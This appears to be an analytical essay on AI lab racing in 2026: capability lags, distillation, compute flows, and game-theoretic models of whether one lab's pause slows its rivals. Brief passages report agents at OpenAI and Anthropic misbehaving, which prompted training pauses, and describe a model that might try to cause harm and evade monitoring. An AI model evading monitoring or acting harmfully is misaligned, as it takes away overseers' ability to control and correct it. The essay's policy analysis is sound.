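Epoch puts the average lag of open-weight models since January 2026 at about four months. A single model's lag can be measured from the date any model first scored as high. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model, scored 157.3 and came out on 16 July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro was the first model to reach that level, on 5 March, 4.4 months earlier. By the same measure, Kimi K2.6, released in April, was five months behind, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, was nearly seven. Four months is therefore at the short end for individual models.

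The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, placed two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

Developers' own estimates of the gap can be smaller than independent ones. DeepSeek described its V4 model, released in April 2026, as three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). On Epoch's index, V4 Pro scored slightly below GPT-5, which had come out eight and a half months earlier.

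### Where the estimates go wrong

All of these figures use release dates. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself for h₁ months before release and the follower does so for h₂ months, the lag between their releases is L + h₂ − h₁, where L is the lag between the dates they first had the capability. The release lag equals L if both labs hold their models for equally long, but it understates L if the leader waits longer. For example, if the releases are two months apart, and the leader held its model for four months and the follower for one, L is five months.

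Judging by release dates can also misidentify the leader. Google took first place on 31 March 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost it 16 days later to OpenAI's o3. But OpenAI had announced o3 on 20 December 2024, more than three months before Google's release, so Google may never have been ahead, unless OpenAI improved o3 a great deal before releasing it.

Mythos raises the same problem on a larger scale. By release dates, OpenAI led from December 2025 until June 2026. Amodei says Anthropic led while it withheld Mythos, but the public scores for that spring don't show this. Epoch has a cyber score for an early version of Mythos but no general score, so outsiders can't use the index to check his account.

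Safeguards add a smaller error in the same direction when Anthropic leads. The company sells Fable with stricter limits than Mythos has, and outside testers could test only Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some questions triggered those limits, and the model either refused or passed the question to the weaker Opus 4.8. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's index. A tester who counts the weaker model's answers measures what customers get, which is less capable than what Anthropic has.

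Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a base model is one that has had no training beyond pretraining. If several labs reported perplexity on the same text, with the dates they finished pretraining, outsiders could compare unreleased models. The comparison would still miss whatever the labs added later through RL.

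Tests that have become too easy make gaps look small. In Epoch's formula, a small difference in capability changes the score about 13 times as much when a model is at 50% as when it is at 98%. Two models that both score 98% could be months apart, so a short lag inferred from near-perfect scores is probably an underestimate. The index is less affected than any single test because it includes harder ones, but new, harder tests must keep being added.

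A general score also may not show who leads in the field that matters. Epoch publishes separate scores for mathematics, software and cybersecurity. A model with a general score of 155 might score 160 in mathematics, a difference of about four months at the usual rate of progress. TecAdmin notes that in Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on most tests but scored lower on AutomationBench, 51.4% to 53.9%. The order can vary even within one field. In April, the UK AI Security Institute judged GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual cyber tasks, while Transformer thought it slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a whole attack.

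A lab's overall lead can overstate or understate how much delay its pause could cause. If the lab leads overall but trails in cybersecurity, its pause won't delay the first model with a new hacking ability. If its lead is larger in cybersecurity than elsewhere, the overall lead understates the possible delay.

A follower may also match the leader's score without matching its ability. Developers can train for the tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make their lag look shorter than it is. Some of them also train on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* says nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's advanced ability came from distillation rather than its developers' own work.

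High scores don't guarantee usefulness among the leading models either. Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November, more intelligent than Claude Opus 5.5 but less useful in several ways, and he kept using Opus for most things. That is one user's opinion, but how productively researchers can use a model matters more for speeding up AI research than how high it scores.

Finally, every recorded lag comes from a period when the leader was publishing research and selling its models. These lags can therefore be used to estimate L, which assumes no restraint. Any change in the follower's schedule once the leader stops is counted in the follower shift, s.

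The reverse problem arose in 2026, when some lags began to include the effects of restraint, such as Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos and OpenAI's pause in September. For example, Anthropic took 47 days to match GPT-5.5 Pro. If Mythos was already good enough in spring, releasing it then would have shortened that lag.

### The lag in December 2026

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, moving ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The timing suggests a close race, although companies choose their launch dates and may have had the models for different lengths of time before release.

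If Anthropic is now the leader, its history suggests a fairly short lag, since rivals matched its three earlier leading models after 40, 84 and 86 days. In the wider record, the median lag is nearly three months, or about two if near-ties count. Both are consistent with Amodei's description of the leading American labs as often only a few months apart.

A reasonable range for L between the leading American labs in early December 2026 is one to four months, most likely two to three. The range is for general ability, measured by public releases. If the leader has held back its best model for much longer than its closest rival has, the true lag could be more than four months. If the rival has a better model it hasn't released, the lag could be zero.

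## What followers lose and gain when the leader stops

The lags measured so far show how long ago the leader had the follower's current capabilities. To judge a pause, we need to know how long the follower will take to reach the point where the leader stopped. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the backward-looking and forward-looking gaps and warns that the second is a forecast that depends on assumptions about compute, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

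The two gaps can differ a lot. A follower that has been learning from the leader slows down when there is nothing new to learn. It may also speed up if it gets some of the leader's chips, customers or researchers. The follower shift, s, is the net effect.

### Why a six-month lag can take a year to close

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a following one during the takeoff period. The follower's capability, F_B, grows each month by

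a_B × e^(γ_B t) × φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − F_B)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, and the part after it is diffusion, the spread of ideas, methods and model outputs from the leader to the follower.

- a_B is the starting speed of the follower's own research, for a follower whose models can already automate coding.
- e^(γ_B t) is the growth of its research capacity as it adds compute. Gan has this capacity doubling every year.
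- φ(F_B)/φ(0) is the boost to research from the follower's own models, which grows tenfold over the takeoff period.
- F is the leader's capability, so F − F_B is the gap between the two. Each month diffusion closes a fraction δ of whatever gap remains, and it stops once the follower draws level.

As long as the leader keeps advancing, it reopens the gap and gives the follower new work to learn from. Diffusion fades once the leader stops, because the follower has less left to copy each month, until it has only its own research to rely on.

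This is easiest to see in a simpler version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. Suppose a follower is six months behind and has been keeping pace, with about 80% of its progress coming from diffusion. When the leader stops, the equation gives this path:

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap, in months of earlier progress | Follower's speed, compared with before |
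|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 67% |
| 6 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| 12 | 0 | 20% |

The follower covers more than two thirds of the distance in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Gan's full version, in which compute grows and models speed up research, also gives 12 months. In that version, 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from diffusion, which closes 10.6% of the gap each month. If the leader had continued, the follower would have reached the same point after about six months, so s is about +6.

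The shift is even larger for later capabilities, because a follower that has passed the stopped leader has nobody ahead to learn from. In this calibration, the follower's own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full-speed pace. If the leader pauses for 36 months, the follower overtakes it, but the leader still finishes the takeoff period first, in month 39.6.

Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, where they are judgments rather than measurements, and worked out how much diffusion would make the two consistent. The 81% is therefore only as reliable as those judgments. In the constant-speed version, a 12-month catch-up time implies a diffusion share of 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if it is eight.

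The Institute for Progress, a think tank, started from compute instead. According to ChinaTalk, the institute found that leading American labs can use about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, shortens that lead by about six and a half months. ChinaTalk itself concludes that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from the American labs. On these figures, if all the American labs stopped, Chinese labs would probably need between seven and 14 months to catch up, since they could still learn from everything already released. Gan's 12 months falls within that range, but the evidence on how much distillation helps is thin.

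### When the follower is another American lab

Gan's follower is a country whose own research capacity equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would provide. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are much closer to each other in capacity. Gan also calculates catch-up times for stronger followers that are also six months behind when the leader stops. The last column below compares each time with how long the follower would have taken to reach the same point if the leader had continued.

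| Share of follower's initial progress from diffusion | Its own research pace, relative to the leader's | Months to match the stopped leader | Approximate shift s, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 | +6 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 | +3 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 | +1.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 4.4 | 0 |

A follower with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than its lag of six months, because it has more compute now than the leader had when it covered the same ground. This isn't a negative shift, though, because the follower in that row learns nothing from the leader and would have taken 4.4 months whether or not the leader stopped. The backward-looking lag of six months was the wrong number to use for L.

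The lag between the leading American labs is closer to two to three months. For a lag of two and a half months, with equal compute and no diffusion, Gan's formula gives a catch-up time of 2.2 months, without the extra six months in his main example.

Rival labs do learn from each other, so the real figure is presumably higher. In the constant-speed version, if a follower has been keeping pace and gets a share q of its progress from diffusion, then

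catch-up time / lag = −ln(1 − q)/q

With a lag of two and a half months, a diffusion share of 10% gives a shift of about +4 days, 25% gives +11 days, and 50% gives +29 days. The right share for American labs is unknown.

In the equation, followers also have only one leader to learn from. If Anthropic stops, OpenAI can still learn from Google, so it loses only the diffusion that came from Anthropic. In his separate model of racing American labs, Gan instead assumes that any lab's research advances every lab's frontier. He concedes that real releases come with a delay and that labs keep some research private.

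There is some evidence against a strong effect. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds no sign that a developer's next model tends to be better when its rivals are stronger, given how good the developer's previous model was. Developers do improve most in the areas where they lag, but this seems to depend more on their own weakness than on their rivals' strength, possibly because the first gains in an area are easier than later ones.

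If that is right, much of what looks like diffusion is followers finding the easy improvements for themselves, which they would keep doing after the leader stopped. But the analysis is observational. It also filters out anything that helps all developers in the same quarter, as a widely shared idea would, so it could miss substantial diffusion.

### How followers learn from the leader

Papers and blog posts are the most obvious way followers learn from the leader. ChinaTalk adds stolen secrets, talk at San Francisco parties, and a less familiar route through suppliers. Leading labs pay a premium for the newest datasets and RL environments, and the sellers often offer them more widely some months later, at a much lower price. If the leader stopped buying, there would presumably be fewer new environments for followers to buy cheaply later.

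A leader's product also shows rivals that something can be done, which saves them from betting on ideas that might fail. Knowing that reasoning models worked must have helped DeepSeek build R1, though release dates can't show how much. If the leader pauses, rivals keep this knowledge but miss the leader's next demonstration.

Distillation is the best-documented channel from leader to follower. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of these and concentrated on coding by agents. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that OpenAI and Google published evidence of similar campaigns around the same time. ChinaTalk reports that Alibaba collected 151 million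 exchanges in a September campaign. These are accusations by the companies that lost the data, and Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3.

It is less clear how much the copying helps. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a distilled model can approach the original's benchmark scores without learning to recover from its own mistakes. A distilled model studies another model's answers instead of practising on situations it gets itself into, as a model trained by reinforcement learning does. A White House memorandum had made a similar claim in April. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the claim no longer consistently held, citing the cybersecurity skills of the Chinese model GLM 5.1.

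Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks the effect of distillation has been oversold. He accepts that a leading model's outputs are an excellent way to get a new model started on reasoning, but denies that they are the main reason Chinese labs progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the likely impact of the campaigns Anthropic described very mixed, though it agrees that distillation can help a lab catch up much faster. Beren's view is hard to reconcile with Gan's 81%. If he is right, Chinese labs would slow down much less when American ones stop.

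Distillation is also becoming harder, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects them to find workarounds. One already exists, since a model's actions remain visible when it edits files or runs tests on a customer's machine. If the defences hold, followers will fall further behind while the leader is still moving (L rises) and will lose less when it stops (s shrinks).

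American labs have less room to distil each other's models openly. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) reports that all the major companies now forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. Chinese open-weight models offer a legal alternative. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American lab Thinking Machines used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of fine-tuning its Inkling model. If Moonshot had trained Kimi on Claude's outputs, some of Claude's ability could have reached an American competitor this way.

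Researchers who change jobs carry know-how that no customer can extract from a model. In May 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, joined Anthropic, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*. One hire is little evidence of how often researchers move, but it shows that they do move between the labs closest in capability, where distillation probably matters least.

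Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying a rival's methods or training on its outputs mainly helps a lab catch up, and that a lab can overtake only by improving its own methods and data faster than the rival does. This fits Gan's equation, in which diffusion falls to zero when the follower catches up.

### What the leader leaves for others

Resources, most clearly compute, can flow to rivals during a pause. In May 2026, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Musk's company had built it to train Grok, a direct competitor of Claude. SpaceX told investors that such deals let it earn money from idle computing power, according to *Anthropic 与 SpaceX 签署最高 845 亿美元算力协议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

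Anthropic badly needed the chips. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* reports that the company had planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for 80-fold. Its users were complaining about limits and outages. The Standard's *Musk's SpaceX strikes data center deal with Anthropic* describes a general scramble for chips and energy, with American data centre construction struggling to keep up. In a market like this, a competitor will quickly buy whatever a lab leaves unused.

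The same deal shows why freed compute may not speed up a rival's research much. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg reporting that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres. Its mix of chips makes it poorly suited to training, and Anthropic said it would mainly use it to serve customers (Tom's Hardware, *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*). Serving customers there could still free better chips elsewhere for research. SpaceX kept training Grok 5 at its newer site, Colossus II, according to a company filing quoted by Willison (2026).

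If Anthropic paused for longer, some of this capacity could go back to SpaceX. The agreements have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion through 2029. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice once the fixed periods expire in January and March 2027, so the earliest they could end is late April 2027, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Musk has reportedly said he would be willing to take the capacity back. Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, and it must pay for the chips whether or not it uses them.

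A six-week pause releases almost no compute to other labs, because Anthropic keeps its chips and can use them for RL, experiments or its own customers. It has strong reason to do so while demand exceeds supply. A lab that cancelled future orders would free up much more compute for rivals, but only once suppliers had delivered those chips to other buyers.

Customers could also leave the paused lab. When Anthropic was short of chips, it limited use at peak hours, and Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, points out that rationing customers is dangerous when Google and OpenAI are competing for them. A training pause may even help at first, because it frees chips to serve customers. The risk comes later, when a rival's next model is better and the paused lab has nothing to match it. Revenue from customers who switch can then pay for the rival's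 research, though the rival still has to find the chips.

Investors haven't reacted to a short pause as the labs' argument implies they would. Anthropic disclosed its pretraining delay in October, yet it raised about $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. Investors might well treat a year-long halt differently. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the labs' funding is a bet on speed and prevents them from slowing down. Rivals can also raise enormous sums without another lab pausing. In June, Google was planning to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)).

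It is harder to predict how researchers would respond to a pause. Those who want to build the most capable model may leave the paused lab, while those worried about safety may prefer to join it. Karpathy's move to Anthropic doesn't help settle this, since the company was expanding at the time.

### When the shift is positive and when it is negative

Suppose that on the day the leader stops, the follower loses the leader's diffusion but gains some compute for its own research. Assume, as in Gan's papers, that doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute. The constant-speed equation then gives the increase in research compute that would cancel the loss and leave s at zero.

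| Share of follower's progress from the leader | Shift from lost diffusion alone, with a lag of 2.5 months | Extra research compute that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +4 days | 12% |
| 25% | +11 days | 38% |
| 50% | +29 days | 138% |

When the leader stops, a follower slows down if the compute it gains doesn't make up for what it can no longer learn from the leader, and speeds up if the compute more than makes up for it. A Chinese lab that depends heavily on distillation would need a huge increase in compute to break even, which export controls make unlikely. An American lab that does nearly all its own research could come out ahead with a modest increase.

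Compute that a rival receives after 90 days' notice arrives too late to help it close a gap of two and a half months, but it can bring forward capabilities that are a year or more away. A long pause that leads a lab to give up its chips and lose its staff is therefore the most likely to produce a negative shift.

The effect on followers also depends on how the leader stops. If it halts training but keeps selling its best model, followers can continue learning from that model until they match it. If it also withholds finished models, they lose that source. ChinaTalk suggests that if American labs held models back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the balance between them might hardly change.

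Anthropic's six-week postponement would let a rival two and a half months behind get there first only if the rival arrived more than a month earlier than it otherwise would have. To do that, it would need to more than triple its research compute at once, even if it had never learned anything from Anthropic and so lost nothing from the pause.

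## Whether rivals slow down or speed up in response

The follower shift, s, also depends on what rivals decide to do. When the leader pauses, another lab may put more of its chips into research to try to take the lead. Or it may ease off, because it feels less pressure to keep up or because the pause has frightened it. Economists have modelled races like this since the 1970s, and their models predict different responses.

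### The older race models

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled a race in which identical firms each make a single investment in research and the first to finish takes the whole prize. In equilibrium, a firm spends less when its rivals spend more, since it is less likely to win. So if one firm cuts back, the others should spend more. Loury assumes this increase is small, in which case the invention still arrives later when fewer firms compete. In some later models, the response depends on imitation. If the winner gets a perfect patent, more competition makes each firm work harder, but if imitators profit too, more competition may make each firm work less hard.

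Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, argued that competition can make research move faster than is best for society. But they were thinking of ordinary inventions, where going too fast wastes money but doesn't endanger anyone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race that includes the risk of disaster. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how many precautions to take, on a scale from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions builds the first AI. The winning team's level of precautions is also its chance of avoiding a disaster. If the teams know each other's capabilities, and each regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster, the leading team takes precautions equal to its lead. If that lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the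 chance of avoiding disaster falls from 40% to 20%.

One argument against pausing early is that a lab that uses up its lead has less room for caution at the end. But in the model, the teams all choose once and at the same time, so no team can respond to another's pause.

### Why a racing lab refuses a month's delay

Gan's model of racing labs gives each lab a reason to hurry and a reason to slow down. Each of N labs chooses what share of its compute to put into capability research during the takeoff period. Lab n's payoff is

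U_n = e^(−H) × e^(−rT_n) × (Πp_n + B)

- H is the cumulative hazard, the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period and across all the labs. The chance that no catastrophe happens is e^(−H). Each lab contributes one Nth of H if all go at the same speed.
- T_n is the month in which lab n finishes, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future, 0.25% a month.
- B is what each lab is worth if there is no catastrophe, even if it doesn't win the race.
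- Π is the extra prize for the winner, which Gan sets at three times B.
- p_n is lab n's chance of winning that prize.

The chance of winning depends on how early the lab finishes compared with the others:

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / (the sum of e^(−κT_m) over all labs)

Gan sets κ, the contest sensitivity, at 0.075. At that value, a lab that finishes a year before two rivals who tie with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third if all three finish together. Finishing first helps, but customers may still switch to a later model.

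With three evenly matched labs, finishing a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning from 33.3% to 35.0%. That increases its expected winnings, Πp + B, by about 2.5%. Receiving them a month sooner adds another 0.25% because of discounting, so a month's delay lowers the lab's expected payoff by about 2.75%.

Suppose that a month's delay by all three labs would lower H by 0.03, raising everyone's payoff by about 3%. The labs should agree to it, because the delay would reduce each lab's payoff by only 0.25% and wouldn't change anyone's chance of winning. A lab that delayed alone would lower H by only 0.01, so it would gain 1% but lose 2.75%, and it would refuse. It would agree to delay alone only if a month's delay by all three labs lowered H by at least 0.083, three times its 2.75% loss. That is 33 times the reduction needed to justify a joint delay.

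In Gan's baseline, the three labs race through the takeoff period in 18 months, put half of their compute into research, and face a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, put 0.06% of their compute into research, and face a 6% risk.

The figures for the common rule are results of the model, but Gan used those for the race to set it up. The 75% and the 18 months come from the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the 50% research share and chose κ so that the labs would race at that share. Nobody has measured κ for the real labs. If it is half Gan's value, the labs in the model put 8% of their compute into research and take 29 months. If it is twice that value, they put in 95%, the most the model allows, and take less than 15 months.

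### One lab slows down

In this model, one lab's restraint can change a rival's choice only by affecting the prize. Restraint also makes the world safer, but by the same factor however fast the rival goes, so the added safety doesn't change the rival's best speed.

When one lab slows down, the others become more likely to win. On the one hand, this makes speed more rewarding, because a month's head start counts for more in a close contest between two labs than for one contender among several. On the other hand, a lab that already expects to win has more to lose from a catastrophe, and a further increase in its chances is worth proportionally less. If all the labs start level and one slows down slightly, Gan shows that its rivals slow down too if

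Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. With two labs, the rival always slows down. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each lab is worth anyway, and with five it must be more than 15 times. Gan's baseline has three labs and a prize of exactly three times B, so a slight slowdown by one lab gets no response at all.

It isn't obvious how many labs to count. If only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have a real chance, a moderately large prize is enough for one lab's slowdown to lead the others to slow down. If Meta and SpaceXAI do too, the prize would have to be enormous. The formula also describes labs that can still speed up or slow down, but in Gan's baseline, four or five labs already race as fast as the model allows, so they couldn't speed up.

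A large slowdown by one lab makes the other two slow down, because they are left in something close to a two-lab race. The table gives Gan's results, with the delays calculated from his arrival formula.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Restrained lab's own delay | Frontier delay | Risk of catastrophe | Risk if every lab used the restrained lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
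| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 10 months | 0.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 15 months | 0.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 51 months | 2.1 months | 57% | 6% |

All three labs start level here, so the lag L is zero and the whole frontier delay comes from rivals choosing to slow down. Even a lab that nearly halts its work delays the frontier by only two months, and rivals cancel about 95% of the delay in each case. The model therefore largely supports the labs' argument about timing.

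It supports the argument less on safety. One lab's restraint achieves 27% to 30% of the risk reduction that the same restraint by every lab would. Most of that reduction comes from the restrained lab itself. If it cut its research share to 0.06% and its rivals didn't react, the risk would still fall from 75% to about 61%. The rivals' slowdown only lowers it further to 57%. But this benefit depends on each lab being a separate source of danger. If most of the danger comes from whichever lab gets there first, a careful lab that arrives four years later prevents very little.

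### If the labs published everything

Gan also works out what would happen if every lab published its capability research immediately. The labs would then share a single frontier, so none could get ahead by working faster, and they would no longer have a reason to rush for the prize. Because each lab's research would move everyone forward, each would take full account of the danger it added. In equilibrium, the labs would choose the same slow pace as under the common rule.

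Real publication falls well short of this ideal. A lab that delays publishing has a head start until it does, and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race on that part. The model also leaves out the possibility that foreign rivals could read the findings. The leading labs are moving away from open publication, since Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their AI models' full reasoning to prevent copying.

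Full publication also wouldn't make one lab's restraint more effective. The equilibrium fixes only the labs' average contribution to the shared research. If one lab contributed less than its share, the others would have an incentive to contribute more until the average returned to its equilibrium level.

### When labs can watch each other

In Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. A lab can't pause for six weeks, see what its rivals do, and then decide whether to resume. His result for a single lab's restraint is therefore about a permanent policy, and it applies poorly to the pauses of 2026.

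*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast they develop AI capability at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's capability increases.

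The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety.

| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle into | With α = 2, β = 1, g = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or keeping pace with safety | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not racing whatever happens | Above 1 |

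In the middle range, the leader's best choice depends on how it expects its rival to respond. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm starts slightly ahead and level with safety. If it slows to the safe pace, its rival races until it catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe permanently and the leader is better off for having slowed. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its head start for a short period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only 1.5%, but a leader that expects this response will race.

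A rival that is behind races whether or not it would cooperate after catching up, so its behaviour during the pause can't show which it will do. If OpenAI kept working at full speed while Anthropic waited, it might slow down once it caught up, or it might keep racing.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes cooperation harder. If firms can develop models in secret for some time, one that stops cooperating can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. For hazards in the middle range, the firms can keep a safe pace only if this hidden period is short enough. Anthropic held Mythos back from the public for about four months, so the hidden period for real labs isn't negligible, although Anthropic had announced the model in April.

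Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The results probably differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close behind can only cut its precautions, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also respond to a rival's restraint with their own and punish a firm that breaks away. Labs decide how fast to go over and over, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption is more realistic. But their model has only two firms, and with five it would be harder to tell who had broken away and to agree on a response.

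Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are more optimistic about restraint by one firm. In their model, firms divide resources between speed and safety, and the industry puts a larger share into speed when there are more firms. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, if one firm convincingly commits to more safety and a more cautious pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off.

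A lab that can resume whenever it likes hasn't convincingly committed to much, and a six-week delay gives a rival little reason to change its plans for the next year. In the same model, however, if the market is large enough, firms keep racing even when they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they had taken part.

Besides mathematical models, there is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants based their choices partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A cautious leader might therefore prompt some caution from its rival, especially as the rival catches up. But the leader might become reckless if it fell behind. Participants had much less at stake than a company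 does, so this is weak evidence about how OpenAI or Google would behave.

### A pause as a warning

In all the AI race models above, everyone already knows how dangerous the research is, so rivals can't learn anything about the danger from a pause. The models therefore leave out the main hope of those who want one lab to stop alone, that a costly pause would persuade other labs and governments that the danger is real.

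Persuading a rival that the risk is higher could slow it considerably. In Gan's model, the benefit of delay is proportional to the cumulative hazard, so a lab that puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% sees about a fifth as much benefit in a month's delay as one that puts it at 75%. With the same prize at stake, the less worried lab would race as fast as it could. If it came to believe the risk was 75%, it would put only half of its compute into research.

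A pause is convincing evidence that a lab is worried only if an unworried lab wouldn't accept the same losses. A short postponement is therefore weak evidence. Anthropic could keep selling its models during its delay, and the delay didn't stop it from raising money. A year without any new models would be much more convincing, but the lab might have no lead left when it resumed, and perhaps little money.

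Even an expensive pause may not persuade anyone if the lab doesn't explain it. Critics of the signalling argument say a pause has failed if the main question in the newspapers is why the company stopped. They compare such a pause to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023. The board said only that he hadn't been consistently candid and gave no convincing evidence, and he was back within days. On this view, a lab that wants others to stop has to show them evidence that would frighten their own specialists too.

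In one proposal, a lab first finds that several independent safeguards have failed on the same model. For example, the model might be able to cause great harm, show signs that it would try to, and evade monitoring. The lab would try hard to fix this, so that nobody could accuse it of giving up early. After outside evaluators had checked the evidence, the lab would present it to the other labs, and only then ask governments to act. A pause would be one part of the case, and perhaps not the most persuasive part.

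I find this more plausible than the idea that rivals would follow a pause for its own sake, but it has a serious difficulty.

Other specialists might learn how to build the dangerous model from the same evidence that would frighten them. If the danger is real but hard to demonstrate, a lab that waits for proof will act too late.

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November doesn't pass the critics' test. Anthropic was cautious because it wanted to meet a higher standard, which gives OpenAI no new reason to be cautious. Mythos came closer to passing because outsiders could easily understand its danger.

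### What rivals did in 2026

The pauses in August, the most tempting example of one lab following another, may have been independent decisions. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its RL, and Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had done something similar. Both companies had just discovered that their own agents had misbehaved, which could have led each to pause regardless of what the other did.

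The timing and content of the pauses also point to a shared cause. Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks, so it probably began before OpenAI's announcement if it was over or nearly over when Anthropic disclosed it. The two companies also stopped different kinds of work, and each pause seems better suited to the company's own problem than to matching a competitor.

OpenAI's broader pause came in September, the same month as Amodei's first essay on pacing the frontier, but the trigger was another accident with an agent. Anthropic's postponement of pretraining was the only one of the four pauses that no accident prompted. Anthropic may have learned something from OpenAI's accidents when it made that decision, but that is different from following OpenAI's pause, since it could have learned the same thing if OpenAI had kept training.

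A pause would be better evidence of imitation if the lab had no accident of its own, stopped soon after a competitor did, and gave the competitor's pause as a reason. None of these four pauses meets all three conditions.

There is no clear sign of rivals speeding up either. Anthropic disclosed its delay in its 26 October filing. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about three weeks later, and Google released a new flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, in November. The delay didn't stop these launches, but they aren't evidence that it made the other labs hurry, because pretraining alone can take months and both companies must have started work on these models long before October. If a rival did change its plans because of the delay, the effect would probably first appear in models released in 2027.

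Rivals have followed each other much more readily on outside scrutiny. When Anthropic promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-like access, OpenAI promised within days to match it. Fudenberg and Koh note that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk all soon voiced support for Amodei's wider call to pace the frontier, but this support doesn't require any of them to slow down.

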